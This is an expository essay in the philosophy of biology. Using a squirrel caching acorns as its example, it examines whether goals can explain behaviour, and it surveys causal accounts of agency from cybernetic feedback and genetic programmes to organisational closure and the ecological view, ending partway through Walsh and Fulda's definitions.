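# The Conditions and the Content of Teleological Explanation, and Whether Origin Bears on Agency

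## What is a teleological explanation, and why does it seem to conflict with causal explanation?

A teleological explanation explains something by the goal it serves. For example, the heart beats in order to circulate the blood, and a bird gathers twigs in order to build a nest. Aristotle counted "to be healthy" as a proper answer to why a man is walking about, in a passage of the *Physics* that the psychologists Lombrozo and Carey (2006) quote. The word "teleology" came much later, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. According to Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the German philosopher Christian Wolff coined it in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things.

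Modern science developed through explanations that cite causes rather than goals. Biologists still use both kinds, and philosophers have argued for centuries over whether the two are compatible. More recent questions are what must be true of a system before it is appropriate to explain its behavior by its goals, what such an explanation tells us, and whether a system can have goals of its own if somebody designed it or it has the wrong sort of past. We start with the older question of compatibility, using a squirrel as an example.

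### One acorn, two explanations

In October a squirrel picks up an acorn, carries it a few metres, digs a hole and buries it. Why?

One answer gives the causes. The squirrel finds the acorn and inspects it. In *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014) offered wild fox squirrels a series of fifteen hazelnuts and peanuts and recorded how they assessed each nut by flicking their heads and turning it in their paws. The squirrels put more effort into assessing and storing a nut when it was a hazelnut or when food was scarce, and less towards the end of a session, as the scarcity eased. Season probably matters as well, as it does for some hoarding birds. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* notes that black-capped chickadees store more when the days grow shorter. A complete causal explanation would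 combine such facts, from the length of the day and the feel of the nut to the nerves and muscles of the forelegs. All of these causes act before the acorn is buried or while the squirrel is burying it.

The other answer is that the squirrel buries the acorn in order to eat it in winter. Scientists freely talk this way. Chow (2023), in *Flying squirrels, hidden treasures*, writes that many animals hoard food "to prepare for times of low supply". This answer contains nothing about nerves or day length. It would still apply if the squirrel had put the acorn in a tree cavity or between two logs, as grey squirrels also do.

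Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. Both answers have the same explanandum, the burying. In the causal answer, the explanans is the events and states that lead up to the burying. In the teleological answer, it is a goal, an outcome for the sake of which the squirrel acts. The burying is a means, something that contributes to reaching the goal. The squirrel is the agent, a system to which one can ascribe goals of its own.

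Calling the squirrel an agent here does not imply that it deliberates, or even that it is conscious of what it is after. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, the biologist Ayala (1970) does not require intention either. He defines an explanation as teleological when it accounts for the presence of an object or process in a system by what that object or process contributes to some state or property of the system. On his account, the contribution must be the reason the object or process is there. Digging also loosens the soil, but no one would say that the squirrel digs in order to loosen the soil.

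### Four claims that cannot all be true

So far the two answers don't conflict. The problem is how a meal in January could explain digging the previous October. Nahas (2025) writes in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation in the philosophy of biology, that if teleological explanations cite goals, and to explain something is to cite its causes, then goals have to be causes. The full argument rests on four claims, each of which seems harmless on its own.

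1. Goals explain. Some behaviour occurs for the sake of a goal, and citing the goal explains the behaviour.
2. Only causes explain. To explain why something happened is to cite what caused it.
3. Causes do not come after their effects.
4. Goals lie in the future. The goal of a piece of behaviour comes about, if it ever does, after the behaviour.

These four claims cannot all be true: the winter meal explains the burying, only causes explain, the meal comes months after the burying, and a cause never comes after its effect. The first two imply that the meal causes the burying, which the last two rule out.

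This is the problem of backward causation. Spinoza gave its most famous statement in the seventeenth century, when he argued that the doctrine of ends turns nature upside down because it treats as a cause what is really an effect. Pasnau points out in a chapter of *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality* (2001) that Thomas Aquinas had listed the same objection four hundred years earlier, as the first difficulty for his own view that agents act for the sake of ends.

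A further difficulty is that the goal may never be achieved. This is easy to miss when the problem is described as events happening in the wrong order. If a jay steals the acorn or the squirrel dies in November, there is no winter meal, yet "in order to eat it in winter" still seems a good explanation of what the squirrel did in October. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), uses this feature of goals to defend them. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and if it never does, there is no future cutting that could affect the present.

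That reply seems right as far as it goes, since the explanation is the same for the lucky squirrel and the unlucky one, and so presumably does not depend on a future event in either case. But this leaves open what the explanation can cite in October instead of a backward cause. *What does it mean to be an agent?* summarises this worry as an argument from non-actuality, which the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh discusses. The goal is not actual while the means are under way, and it is hard to see how something non-actual could affect anything. John Duns Scotus, who taught around 1300, had considered the same worry as a dilemma, since an end that already exists is no longer something to be achieved, and an end that does not exist cannot cause anything.

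### What each response gives up

The most direct response is to deny that goals explain anything. Spinoza denied it of nature at large, though he allowed that human beings act on account of ends. Bertrand Russell, whom Von Glasersfeld quotes, thought experience had shown that asking what earlier circumstances caused an event leads to scientific knowledge, while asking what purpose it served does not. Milder responses keep the language of goals but give it a lesser role. Colin Pittendrigh, the biologist who introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958, distinguished describing a process in terms of a goal from explaining it by one. The 2026 paper *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* accepts talk of goals as a useful shorthand for systems that physics and chemistry could in principle explain without it.

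On any of these views, a person who hears that the squirrel is storing food for the winter has not, strictly speaking, learned why it is digging. That may be right, but the puzzle alone gives no reason to accept it, because it shows only that one of the four claims is false, not which one.

A more popular response is that goals exist in the present, not the future. Aquinas answered his own objection this way, arguing that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's thoughts. Modern versions appeal to a desire or a mental representation, which exists before the action and can cause it in the ordinary way. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, uses "causalism" for the thesis that explanations of intentional action are both causal and teleological. Jenkins and Nolan (2008), in *Backwards explanation*, likewise observe that an explanation that cites a present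 goal is teleological without being backwards.

This move has two versions, which are easily confused. In the first, the thought of the meal replaces the meal as the cause, so the end itself, strictly speaking, causes nothing. Pasnau argues that the medieval authors meant something stronger. For Avicenna, the eleventh-century philosopher whose account became the standard one, when you set out to meet a friend, the meeting itself is the cause, in so far as it exists in your mind. Few people now would accept the metaphysics, but Avicenna was trying to respect the fact that the explanation cites the meeting or the meal that the person wants, rather than a thought of it.

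Both versions require a thinker, which makes them hard to apply to the squirrel. A squirrel in its first autumn has never lived through a winter, and it is far from obvious that it has one in mind. Aquinas held that acting for an end requires some cognition of the end, and concluded that God must supply this cognition where a natural thing lacks it. Few biologists will want to accept that conclusion.

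They are more likely to look for the goal in the past. Squirrels that buried nuts got through the winter and bred, and their descendants inherited the habit. Ayala, who takes this approach, says that the end-state comes later than the thing it explains and is not its efficient cause, meaning the cause that brings it about. On his account, natural selection explains a trait by what the trait contributed to reproduction. Philosophers developed related ideas in the 1970s, the best known being Larry Wright's analysis of functions. This kind of explanation needs no future cause and no thought on the squirrel's part. However, it most directly explains why squirrels have the habit, which leaves open whether it also explains why this squirrel put this acorn in this hole.

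Hardly anyone rejects the claim that causes do not come after their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation*, physicists and philosophers occasionally invoke backward causation to make sense of results in quantum mechanics. Even if they are right, backward causation would not help here, because if the squirrel dies in November, there is no later meal to cause the earlier digging.

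The remaining claim is that only causes explain. Ayala points out that *aition*, the Greek word that Latin authors translated as "cause", means a ground of explanation, whatever can answer a question about a thing. Only one of Aristotle's four kinds of *aition*, the efficient cause, is a cause in the modern sense. If this is right, Aristotle never held that only causes in this sense explain, and his final causes need not act on anything. Among contemporary philosophers, Walsh and Fermín Fulda hold that goals explain without being causes, and Nahas builds on their view. Its defenders must say what a non-causal explanation is, and why a goal that may never come about should explain anything.

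Jenkins and Nolan give some independent reason to doubt that explaining always means citing causes. People say that a volcano is smoking because it is going to erupt soon, and that a man is tidying his flat because his brother is coming tomorrow. It is natural to reply that the real explanation must be something earlier, such as rising magma or a telephone call. Jenkins and Nolan examine several attempts to explain the examples away and reject them all. Whether or not they are right, the volcano example shows that the puzzle about time and the puzzle about goals are different, though they overlap. The volcano has no goals, so an explanation can cite a later event without being teleological. An explanation can also cite a goal someone has now without citing any later event.

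Nahas thinks twentieth-century attempts to resolve this conflict mostly failed in one of two ways. Some reduced goals to familiar kinds of causes or laws, and then failed to show what was distinctive about teleological explanation. Others kept it distinctive by making it non-causal, but the result was a description that explained nothing.

### Purposiveness and teleology

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "teleology" both for a feature of certain things and for a way of explaining them. Nahas calls the feature "purposiveness" and reserves "teleology" for the mode of explanation. A system is purposive if it has goals towards which it works, and an explanation is teleological if it cites those goals. The squirrel is purposive whether or not anybody explains what it does, and "in order to eat it in winter" is a teleological explanation of its behaviour.

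Ayala uses "teleology" in both senses within a few pages. He first defines it as a kind of explanation, but later writes that living organisms "exhibit internal teleology", which makes it something an organism has. The shift matters only when someone draws a conclusion from it. For example, "Natural selection accounts for teleology" could mean that selection explains how there came to be animals that work towards goals. It could also mean that selection explains what we learn from a goal-citing explanation, or even that we could do without such explanations. A person might accept the claim about animals and reject the claims about explanations, and Ayala does something like this. He credits selection with producing organs and behaviour that serve ends, but still holds that explanations in terms of those ends are indispensable to biology.

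The claim that goals explain, as stated above, has two parts. The first is that some behaviour occurs for the sake of a goal, which concerns purposiveness. The second, that citing the goal explains the behaviour, concerns teleology. Pittendrigh could therefore deny that goals explain anything while agreeing that organisms really are organised towards ends.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic purpose

A knife also has a purpose. It is for cutting because somebody made it for that or uses it for that. If its owner decides to prop a window open with it, it acquires another purpose without doing anything. A purpose is extrinsic if it comes from a maker, a user or a larger whole. A squirrel works towards growing, feeding itself and raising young by its own activity, and a purpose that a thing has in this way is intrinsic. A thing with intrinsic purposes can still depend on its surroundings, as a squirrel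 depends on acorns and soil.

Nahas traces the contrast to Aristotle and Kant. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant observed that organisms and artifacts both show the kind of intricate order that we associate with skilled craft and that matter left to itself would be very unlikely to form. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and Kant knew of no artifact that did. He attributed these abilities to their organisation, in which each part is both a means and an end for the others. Aristotle had earlier held that a living thing is by nature purposive in its own right because it has a soul.

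An acorn has purposes of both kinds. Aristotle held that acorns do not exist to feed squirrels, even though they nourish them. In Ayala's retelling, an acorn's natural end is to become an oak, and its role as a winter food store comes from the squirrel.

Extrinsic purposes depend on intrinsic ones. A knife has a purpose only because somebody with purposes made it or picked it up, and Nahas concludes that not all purposes can be extrinsic. The inference is good, but it does not show that a thing with an extrinsic purpose has no intrinsic purposes. A horse kept for ploughing, for example, still grazes for purposes of its own.

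Ayala draws a similar distinction, calling the purposes of organisms "internal" and those of tools and self-regulating machines "external". But he sorts purposes by whether they came from natural selection or from a mind with a plan, whereas the definition above sorts them by whose activity sustains them. The two methods give the same result for squirrels and knives. They would give different results for a thing that somebody built but that kept itself going, because Ayala's method makes its purposes external by definition, while under the other we have to look at what the thing does.

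## How do the conditions for a teleological explanation differ from its content?

Someone who says that a squirrel buries an acorn in order to eat it in winter claims that burying the acorn is a suitable way to get a meal later. The speaker also takes for granted that a squirrel is the kind of thing that can seek a meal. Nahas calls the claim the content of a teleological explanation, and what the speaker takes for granted its conditions. If we say that a stone rolled into a ditch in order to get out of the wind, the explanation has a clear content, but stones do not meet the conditions.

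### What we learn and what we take for granted

Nahas uses "content" to mean all the information a teleological explanation gives about the thing it explains. We learn that burying an acorn can lead to a meal, and also that burying it suited the squirrel's goal, given its abilities and surroundings. It follows that the squirrel would have acted differently in other circumstances, such as by using a tree cavity if the ground had been frozen. We also get a standard for judging the behaviour, by which a squirrel that buries its acorn in full view of a jay has used a poor means to its goal. Finally, we see how separate steps belong together. Carrying an acorn away from a tree makes little sense by itself, but it does as the first part of storing it.

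The conditions are what the world has to be like for an explanation with this content to be appropriate. In 1917 the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry asked what phrases such as "in order to" and "for the sake of" call attention to in the world. Nahas answers that they call attention to the agency of living things.

Nahas claims that agency is necessary for a teleological explanation, not that it is sufficient. A squirrel that slips off a wet branch is an agent, but it does not fall for the sake of anything. The explanation must involve an agent, but the thing explained need not be one. Hearts and knives, for example, are not agents. Nahas explains their functions by what they contribute to an agent's goals.

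Nahas credits earlier philosophers with parts of the distinction. He takes the term "content" from a 2014 essay by Walsh. He finds in the work of Larry Wright and Ernest Nagel the point that spelling out what we mean when we explain something by a goal is a separate task from working out what the world must be like for such explanations to apply.

Wright addressed the content of teleological explanations in 1968, when he argued that teleological expressions do not translate into causal ones. In 1972 he addressed their conditions, arguing that we are justified in using these expressions when goal-directedness is the best account of how something behaves. He thought that we can often simply observe this, as when a cat stalks a bird.

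Nagel returned to the subject in his Dewey Lectures at Columbia in March 1977. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012) discusses them together with his 1961 book *The Structure of Science*. According to Nahas, Nagel had argued in 1961 that the biology of whole organisms would eventually reduce to mechanistic biology. So a philosopher can separate the two tasks without believing that explanations by goals are irreducible, and the distinction alone doesn't settle whether they are.

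### Three claims in one

The claim that the conditions can be causal while the content cannot is really a combination of three claims.

- A teleological explanation applies only where there is an agent. This is Nahas's claim.
- One can say in causal terms what makes something an agent. Autonomy theorists such as Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich hold this, and they point to the way an organism's parts produce and maintain one another.
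- The content of a teleological explanation does not reduce to those conditions, however well we describe them. Nahas, Walsh and Fulda hold this.

Philosophers have accepted some of these claims without the others. Hans Jonas, whose work on living things influenced many of the later writers, agreed that organisms have purposes of their own. But he thought we know this from our own experience of acting and should not try to explain it in terms of anything else. The autonomy theorists try to derive both the conditions and the content from causes. For them, a teleological explanation accounts for why something exists by citing one of its effects. Walsh and Fulda deny that causes give us the content, but they identify agents by their behaviour and leave open what produces it.

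The combined claim is therefore stronger than any of its parts. Someone who thinks each part is 80% likely to be true, and that the parts are independent, should think the whole is only about 50% likely.

Accounts of the conditions and of the content may at least be compatible. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, observe that the organisational accounts address how there can be goal-directed systems at all, while Walsh uses agency to explain why organisms do what they do. On Walsh's view, neither kind of explanation needs the other to be complete. One might therefore take the conditions from the autonomy theorists and the content from Walsh.

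The autonomy theorists' account can be combined with Walsh's only if both concern the same property. They might not, since something could keep its own parts going without ever adjusting its behaviour to its surroundings, or the reverse. If there are such cases, the autonomy theorists have given the causes of one property, while Walsh has shown what we can explain with another. Anyone combining the accounts therefore has to defend each one and also show that the properties coincide. Nahas comes closest to holding the whole claim, though he treats whether science can make sense of the conditions as an open problem.

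### What "cannot be stated in causal terms" might mean

There is a further ambiguity in the claim about content. Someone who says that it cannot be stated in causal terms could mean any of three things:

- No statement about causes has the same meaning as the teleological explanation.
- No facts about causes make the teleological explanation true.
- No causal explanation does the same explanatory work.

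The claim about meaning is the easiest to support. Nahas compares "the turtle went to shore to lay her eggs" with "the turtle went ashore and laid her eggs". If a dog chases the turtle back into the sea before she lays her eggs, the first sentence is still true but the second is false. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis*, reports that many biologists think such statements lose something important without their teleological language.

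However, failures of translation are common and usually harmless. "The soup is hot" does not mean the same as any statement about the motion of molecules, and people knew soup was hot long before they heard of molecules. This does not show that physics cannot explain why soup is hot. If the claim about content were only a claim about meaning, an autonomy theorist could accept it without changing their position.

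The claim about truth is much more ambitious, because it would allow goals to differ even if the causal facts were the same. Two squirrels and their surroundings could be alike in every causal respect, so that each squirrel would do the same thing if the ground froze or a jay landed nearby, and yet only one of them might be storing food for the winter. It is hard to see what this difference would consist in unless living things contain some ingredient that physics and chemistry have missed.

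As Nahas explains Walsh and Fulda's view, every event can have a cause, and causal relationships do, in a certain sense, make teleological explanations true. But Walsh and Fulda deny that citing those relationships explains what a teleological explanation explains.

An example from evolutionary biology shows how the conditions for an explanation could differ from its content. Many species have about equal numbers of males and females, and R. A. Fisher explained why. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce mostly sons then have more grandchildren, and males become more common until the advantage disappears. The reverse happens when females are scarce. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls this an equilibrium explanation because it shows that the population would have reached equal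 numbers from many different starting points.

Suppose we had a full record of the births, matings and deaths in one population. These events make Fisher's explanation true of that population. But someone with only this record would not learn that the numbers of males and females would still have evened out if the population had begun with twice as many females. Following the philosopher Collin Rice, Nahas concludes that causal facts can make an explanation true even when something else does the explaining. In a teleological explanation, that something else would be the way the means depends on the goal.

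So one can consistently reject the claim about truth and accept the claims about meaning and explanatory work. Anyone who accepts the claim about explanatory work must also accept the claim about meaning, since a causal statement with the same meaning would explain just as much. But the example shows only that the combination is possible. Some philosophers would call Fisher's explanation causal because it summarizes many possible causal histories. The population also has no goal of reaching equal numbers, so the case for goals needs a separate argument.

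Biologists' reliance on teleological notions does not settle the matter either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, updated February 2026), the prevailing view is that biology cannot do without these notions because they play an important explanatory role. A philosopher who identifies a trait's function with the past effect for which it was selected can agree, because on that view functional explanations are causal explanations.

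Norms create a harder problem for anyone who rejects the claim about truth, because part of the content of a teleological explanation is that the behaviour was appropriate. Nahas reports Luca Corti's argument that facts about what an organism needs to exist imply nothing about what it ought to do. If no causal facts make it true that the behaviour was appropriate, the claim about truth is correct for this part of the content.

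The best reply is probably to make the norm conditional on the goal. If the squirrel's goal is a winter meal, there is a fact about whether an acorn buried in front of a jay is likely to be there in January, and so about whether another spot would have been better. We do not have to show that the squirrel ought to want the meal. This reply covers judgements about means, but it does not support the autonomy theorists' stronger claim that an organism ought to persist, which is the claim Corti attacks.

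### Mayr's genetic programme

By 1974 Mayr thought that biology had solved the problem of teleology. In his account, which Nahas describes in detail, a process is goal-directed if it owes its direction to a programme, and in organisms the genes contain the programme. The programme is material and exists before the process begins, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. A falling stone also reaches an end point, but Mayr did not count its fall as goal-directed, because only external forces and the laws of nature take it there.

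Mayr did not think that feedback was enough either. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, but a person decides what the temperature should be. He held that the genetic programme sets the goal for an organism as the person does for the thermostat.

Mayr tries to give the conditions in causal terms. Nahas objects that Mayr never explains why meeting these conditions should make it appropriate to explain anything by a goal. For example, some people are born with a mutation that causes a fatal disease in middle age. The mutation is material, exists long before the disease, and leads to a definite end point, yet nobody thinks that these people fall ill for the sake of dying.

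Mayr could not give the obvious reply that natural selection never favoured the mutation for causing the disease, because he insisted that where a programme came from is an entirely independent matter. He could call the mutation an error in the programme only if he already knew what the programme is for, which is what the programme was supposed to explain.

The word "programme" makes this gap easy to overlook. People write computer programs for a purpose, so a process that follows a program already sounds purposive. Nahas points out that any purpose in this comparison is extrinsic, because it belongs to the programmer. Without a programmer, there is only a molecule with certain effects. Nahas adds that later research has not supported the idea that the genome controls development as Mayr supposed, but the objection would hold even if it had.

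### Maturana and Varela on dispensable purposes

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a causal account of living things that was not based on genes. They proposed that organisms are autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually regenerates itself and forms a unit distinct from its surroundings. Their standard example is a cell, in which reactions produce the membrane and the membrane holds the reacting molecules together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces something other than itself.

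Maturana and Varela concluded that a system like this has no goal, although it keeps itself in existence. As Nahas quotes them, notions of purpose and function have "no explanatory value" here, because they do not refer to any process that operates in the system and belong only to an observer's description of it. Nahas thinks one can reach this conclusion without their theory of observers. If we can describe everything that happens in a cell in causal terms, it is unclear why we should cite goals as well.

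Jonas's work later persuaded Varela that living things have purposes, a view he accepted in a paper with Andreas Weber published in 2002, the year after Varela's death. According to Nahas, the account of autopoiesis stayed the same, but Varela changed his view of how much we can learn about other organisms from our own experience. He therefore accepted the same conditions both when he rejected purposes and when he accepted them. This is good evidence that the theory of autopoiesis does not by itself settle whether living things have purposes. It is weaker evidence that no causal theory could settle it, since a better one might.

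The argument that goals are dispensable also has a gap, because it needs the premise that only causes explain, which is one of the four claims that generated the puzzle about the squirrel. If we had a complete causal account of a cell, the causal facts would make true whatever is true of the cell, including any claims about its goals. But someone who distinguishes what makes those claims true from what explains the cell's behaviour could accept that account and still explain the behaviour by the cell's goals. Maturana and Varela can fairly ask, though, what we would learn from the goals that we could not learn from the causal account.

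### Do the conditions and the content come apart?

We cannot tell whether someone has found the right conditions for a teleological explanation unless we already know what such an explanation contains, so we cannot leave the content until after we have described the conditions.

Perry in 1918 and the philosopher Richard Taylor in 1950 both relied on this distinction, each rejecting a proposed condition because it did not fit the content. Perry discussed behaviour that merely keeps a system in balance with its surroundings. He granted that such a response offsets the disturbance, but saw no sense in saying that it occurs in order to do so. Taylor objected to cybernetics, the theory of self-regulating systems, which explained purposive behaviour by feedback. He argued that the cyberneticians had given "purpose" a meaning quite unlike any it normally has.

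A view of the conditions can also shape a view of the content. For the autonomy theorists, an organism is purposive because its activity keeps it in existence, so its purpose is to go on existing. Nahas objects that self-maintenance then enters into every teleological explanation, including many where it does not seem to belong, such as when a person waves at a waiter to get the waiter's attention. Walsh and Fulda avoid this problem, but they use concepts such as "goal" both to say what an agent is and to explain what it does, so their conditions match the content partly because those conditions already include goals.

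The conditions for a teleological explanation are easily confused with its content, as a well-known formula shows. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, takes the formula from Charles Taylor and Wright. It holds that a state B occurs for the sake of a state G if and only if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. This could state the conditions under which it is true that the squirrel buries the acorn for the sake of a meal, or it could state what we mean when we say so. Koons classes Wright's account as causal, although Wright had denied that teleological expressions translate into causal ones. These positions are consistent if the formula gives only the conditions.

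The conditions for a teleological explanation can be described in two ways. We might say that the explanation applies when a system has goals and uses means that suit them. Conditions described this way cannot be separated from the content, because we understand them only if we understand what it is to explain something by a goal. We might also describe whatever gives the system its goals, without mentioning goals. The claim that the conditions can be causal is about conditions described in this second way.

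The word "fragile" works similarly. To know when to call a vase fragile, we have to know that fragile things break easily. The bonds between the atoms in the glass make the vase fragile, but they are not part of the word's meaning, and people can use the word correctly without having heard of them. Likewise, we need to know the content of a teleological explanation to look for the causes of agency, but those causes need not be part of the content.

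A materials scientist can also show why glass with such bonds breaks easily. A causal account of agency should likewise show why a system with the proposed organisation would adjust its means to its goals, and why it could do this well or badly, not just how the system stays alive.

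## Can the conditions be stated in causal terms?

Since the 1940s, scientists and philosophers have traced purposiveness to feedback, to the way an organism's parts maintain one another, to patterns of behaviour, and to the physical fields that surround a system. We can test each proposal on a thermostat, a ball rolling in a bowl, a bacterium and a person. Nearly everyone agrees that a person has goals and a ball has none, so any implication to the contrary counts against a proposal. The thermostat and the bacterium are harder to judge.

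### Negative feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which became a founding text of cybernetics. Wiener and Bigelow had done wartime research on anti-aircraft guns. The paper, which Nahas examines in detail, is famous for the idea that negative feedback explains goal-directed behaviour.

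A system has negative feedback if a departure from some state sets off changes that reduce that departure. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The difference switches the heater on, the room warms up, and at 20 degrees the heater goes off. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops and the heater comes on again. Every step has an ordinary cause, and nothing in the future acts on the present.

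Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set aside what a system is made of and classified its behaviour by how its output relates to its input. They called behaviour active if the system itself supplies the energy, and purposive if it is directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They reserved "teleological" for purposive behaviour that feedback corrects throughout. A homing torpedo behaves teleologically, but a striking snake does not, because the strike is too fast to correct once it has begun. They also ranked predictive behaviour by order, which is the number of paths the system has to foresee together. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, of the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order one, of the target's path and the stone's. On this scheme,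 people are capable of many orders of prediction.

The comparison between machines and organisms led to at least one good hypothesis. Machines with badly adjusted feedback can overshoot their target, overcorrect, and swing more and more wildly. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients do this when they try to pick up a pencil. He told them about purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, and the three proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in voluntary movement.

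This is some evidence that feedback helps people carry out their purposes, but not that it gives them purposes, since a patient whose hand swings past the pencil every time is still reaching in order to pick it up.

The thermostat illustrates Perry's and Richard Taylor's objection that correcting a disturbance is not the same as acting for an end. The switch, the wiring and the difference between 17 and 20 degrees explain everything the heater does. If we call that difference an "error", we add that the room ought to be at 20 degrees, and, as Mayr noted, a person sets that standard. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, the heater would run in warm rooms and stop in cold ones. We could explain its behaviour causally just as completely, and the device would be faulty only relative to what its owner wanted.

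A defender of the feedback account could reply that nobody sets a squirrel's temperature the way someone sets a thermostat. The squirrel's body corrects its own temperature, and the squirrel dies if the temperature goes too far wrong. But on this reply, the temperature matters because the squirrel depends on it, and a system could correct a temperature just as well without depending on it, as a thermostat does.

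The account also has trouble excluding a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after we push it away. Nahas cites William Wimsatt's argument that an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish feedback from a system settling into equilibrium. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could at first say that the ball is passive, since it does not supply its own energy. But in a 1950 paper Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for passive purposive behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. The ball would be easier to exclude by looking inside it, because unlike a thermostat it has no sensor or switch. But in their 1943 paper the three had set such facts aside to describe animals and machines in the same terms.

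### The autonomy theory

The autonomy theorists look for a goal that comes from the organism's own organisation. They start from thermodynamics. An organism stays alive only as long as it takes in matter and energy, and energy does useful work only if something channels it. Petrol burning in an open dish only heats the air, but in an engine the cylinder confines the burning gas so that it pushes a piston.

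The cylinder is an example of a constraint. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio define a constraint as an entity that acts on a process while remaining unaffected by it at the time scale of the process. The time scale matters because cylinders do wear out, but not noticeably during one stroke of the piston. Similarly, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, though the cell eventually has to replace the enzyme.

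A car does not rebuild its cylinders, whereas an organism does rebuild its enzymes. Montévil and Mossio express this difference with the idea of closure. As Nahas reports their definition, a set of constraints *C* realises closure if every constraint *Cᵢ* in the set meets two conditions:

1. *Cᵢ* depends directly on at least one other constraint in *C*.
2. At least one other constraint in *C* depends on *Cᵢ*.

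Roughly, one constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces or maintains the first. In an imaginary cell with only three constraints, an enzyme rebuilds the membrane, the membrane holds a transporter in place, and the transporter lets in the material the cell uses to rebuild the enzyme.

| Part | What it depends on (clause 1) | What depends on it (clause 2) |
|---|---|---|
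| Enzyme | Transporter | Membrane |
| Membrane | Enzyme | Transporter |
| Transporter | Membrane | Enzyme |

Each part meets both clauses, so the set is closed. Incoming material is not a constraint, because the cell uses it up. A set that is closed in this sense still needs a supply from outside, and the theorists describe organisms as closed with respect to constraints but open to matter and energy.

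Suppose that the cell stops making the enzyme, and an experimenter injects fresh enzyme whenever the old enzyme decays. The membrane still depends on the enzyme, so the enzyme still meets clause 2. But the enzyme no longer depends on anything else in the cell, so it fails clause 1. The transporter now fails clause 2, because the material it admits is no longer used to make anything. Leaving the enzyme out of the set would not restore closure, because the membrane would then depend on nothing in the set. The cell might last as long as before, but the experimenter now helps maintain it.

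The needle matters in this example because if the enzyme came in through the transporter, its presence in the cell would arguably still depend on the transporter, and clause 1 would hold. So closure does not require an organism to make everything it uses. Larger networks can also lose a part and remain closed. If a person injects insulin, the heart, lungs and liver still maintain one another.

Clause 1 guarantees a loop in any finite set. If we keep going from each part to one it depends on, we must eventually return to a part we have already visited. Clause 2 excludes by-products, such as a grain of pigment that the cell maintains but that does nothing for it. However, the two clauses do not distinguish one organism from two, because the combined parts of two of these cells lying side by side also meet both clauses. To pick out a single cell, we would have to add that the set cannot be divided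 into two closed sets.

The water cycle is a loop too: the sea feeds the clouds, which feed the rivers, which feed the sea. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, explain why Mossio and Bich nevertheless exclude it. The water changes at every stage, so the seawater, clouds and rain are steps in the process. The constraints on the process are things like the shape of the land. A mountain range forces moist air upwards, producing rain, but the rain does not maintain the mountains and over time wears them down. Mossio and Bich conclude that external conditions are enough to determine the cycle. A living cell, by contrast, helps create the conditions it needs.

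This is why the autonomy theorists treat a cell's continued existence as its goal. An artifact also exists because of what it does, but that is only because somebody makes it for its effects, so Gambarotto and Mossio say that artifacts have only an extrinsic purpose.

Closure is not enough for agency, however. If we clog the transporter of the imaginary cell, the enzyme runs out, then the membrane fails, and the cell dies without doing anything differently. We expect an agent to adjust its behaviour to its circumstances, but this example shows that a system can maintain itself without doing so. Gambarotto and Mossio accept that closure is necessary but not sufficient for autonomy. They also require agency, meaning that the system acts on its surroundings in ways that promote its own maintenance, and regulation, meaning that it modifies its behaviour in response to internal and external changes.

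We can add both to the imaginary cell. Suppose the cell also builds a flagellum, a whip-like thread that propels it, and has a receptor that makes the flagellum beat differently where the material is scarce. The cell now tends to move to places where it can rebuild its enzyme. The flagellum belongs to the closed set, since the cell maintains it and the enzyme now depends on it.

Regulation can probably be defined without reference to goals, even though regulating seems to mean adjusting something for the sake of an end. We can say that a constraint regulates a closed set if it changes with the circumstances, and the set survives in a wider range of circumstances because of those changes. This definition refers only to causes and what would happen under different conditions. It also gives us a reason to expect flexible behaviour, which closure alone does not.

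It is still doubtful whether such a system has the right goals. Salmon swim upriver to spawn, and they die there, so the goal of the journey cannot be their own survival. An autonomy theorist could say that the salmon is an agent because of how it maintains itself, and allow that an agent may have other goals as well. But the theory would then need another way to identify those goals.

### The ecological account

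Walsh and Fulda start instead from what agents do. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda gives persistence and plasticity as the marks of purposive behaviour. A system is persistent if it keeps pursuing a goal despite disturbances, and plastic if it changes course to allow for them. When a gazelle jumps left, the cheetah chasing it turns left too. An amoeba chases other single-celled organisms in much the same pattern, though it has no legs or brain and engulfs its prey. The single-celled *Stentor roeseli* has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order.

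Walsh and Fulda then define an agent with three linked terms:

- A goal is a state that a system tends to reach and maintain, persistently and plastically, by using its repertoire in response to its affordances.
- A repertoire is the range of responses that enable the system to reach its goals.
- An affordance is a feature of the system's situation that helps or hinders it in using its repertoire to reach its goals.

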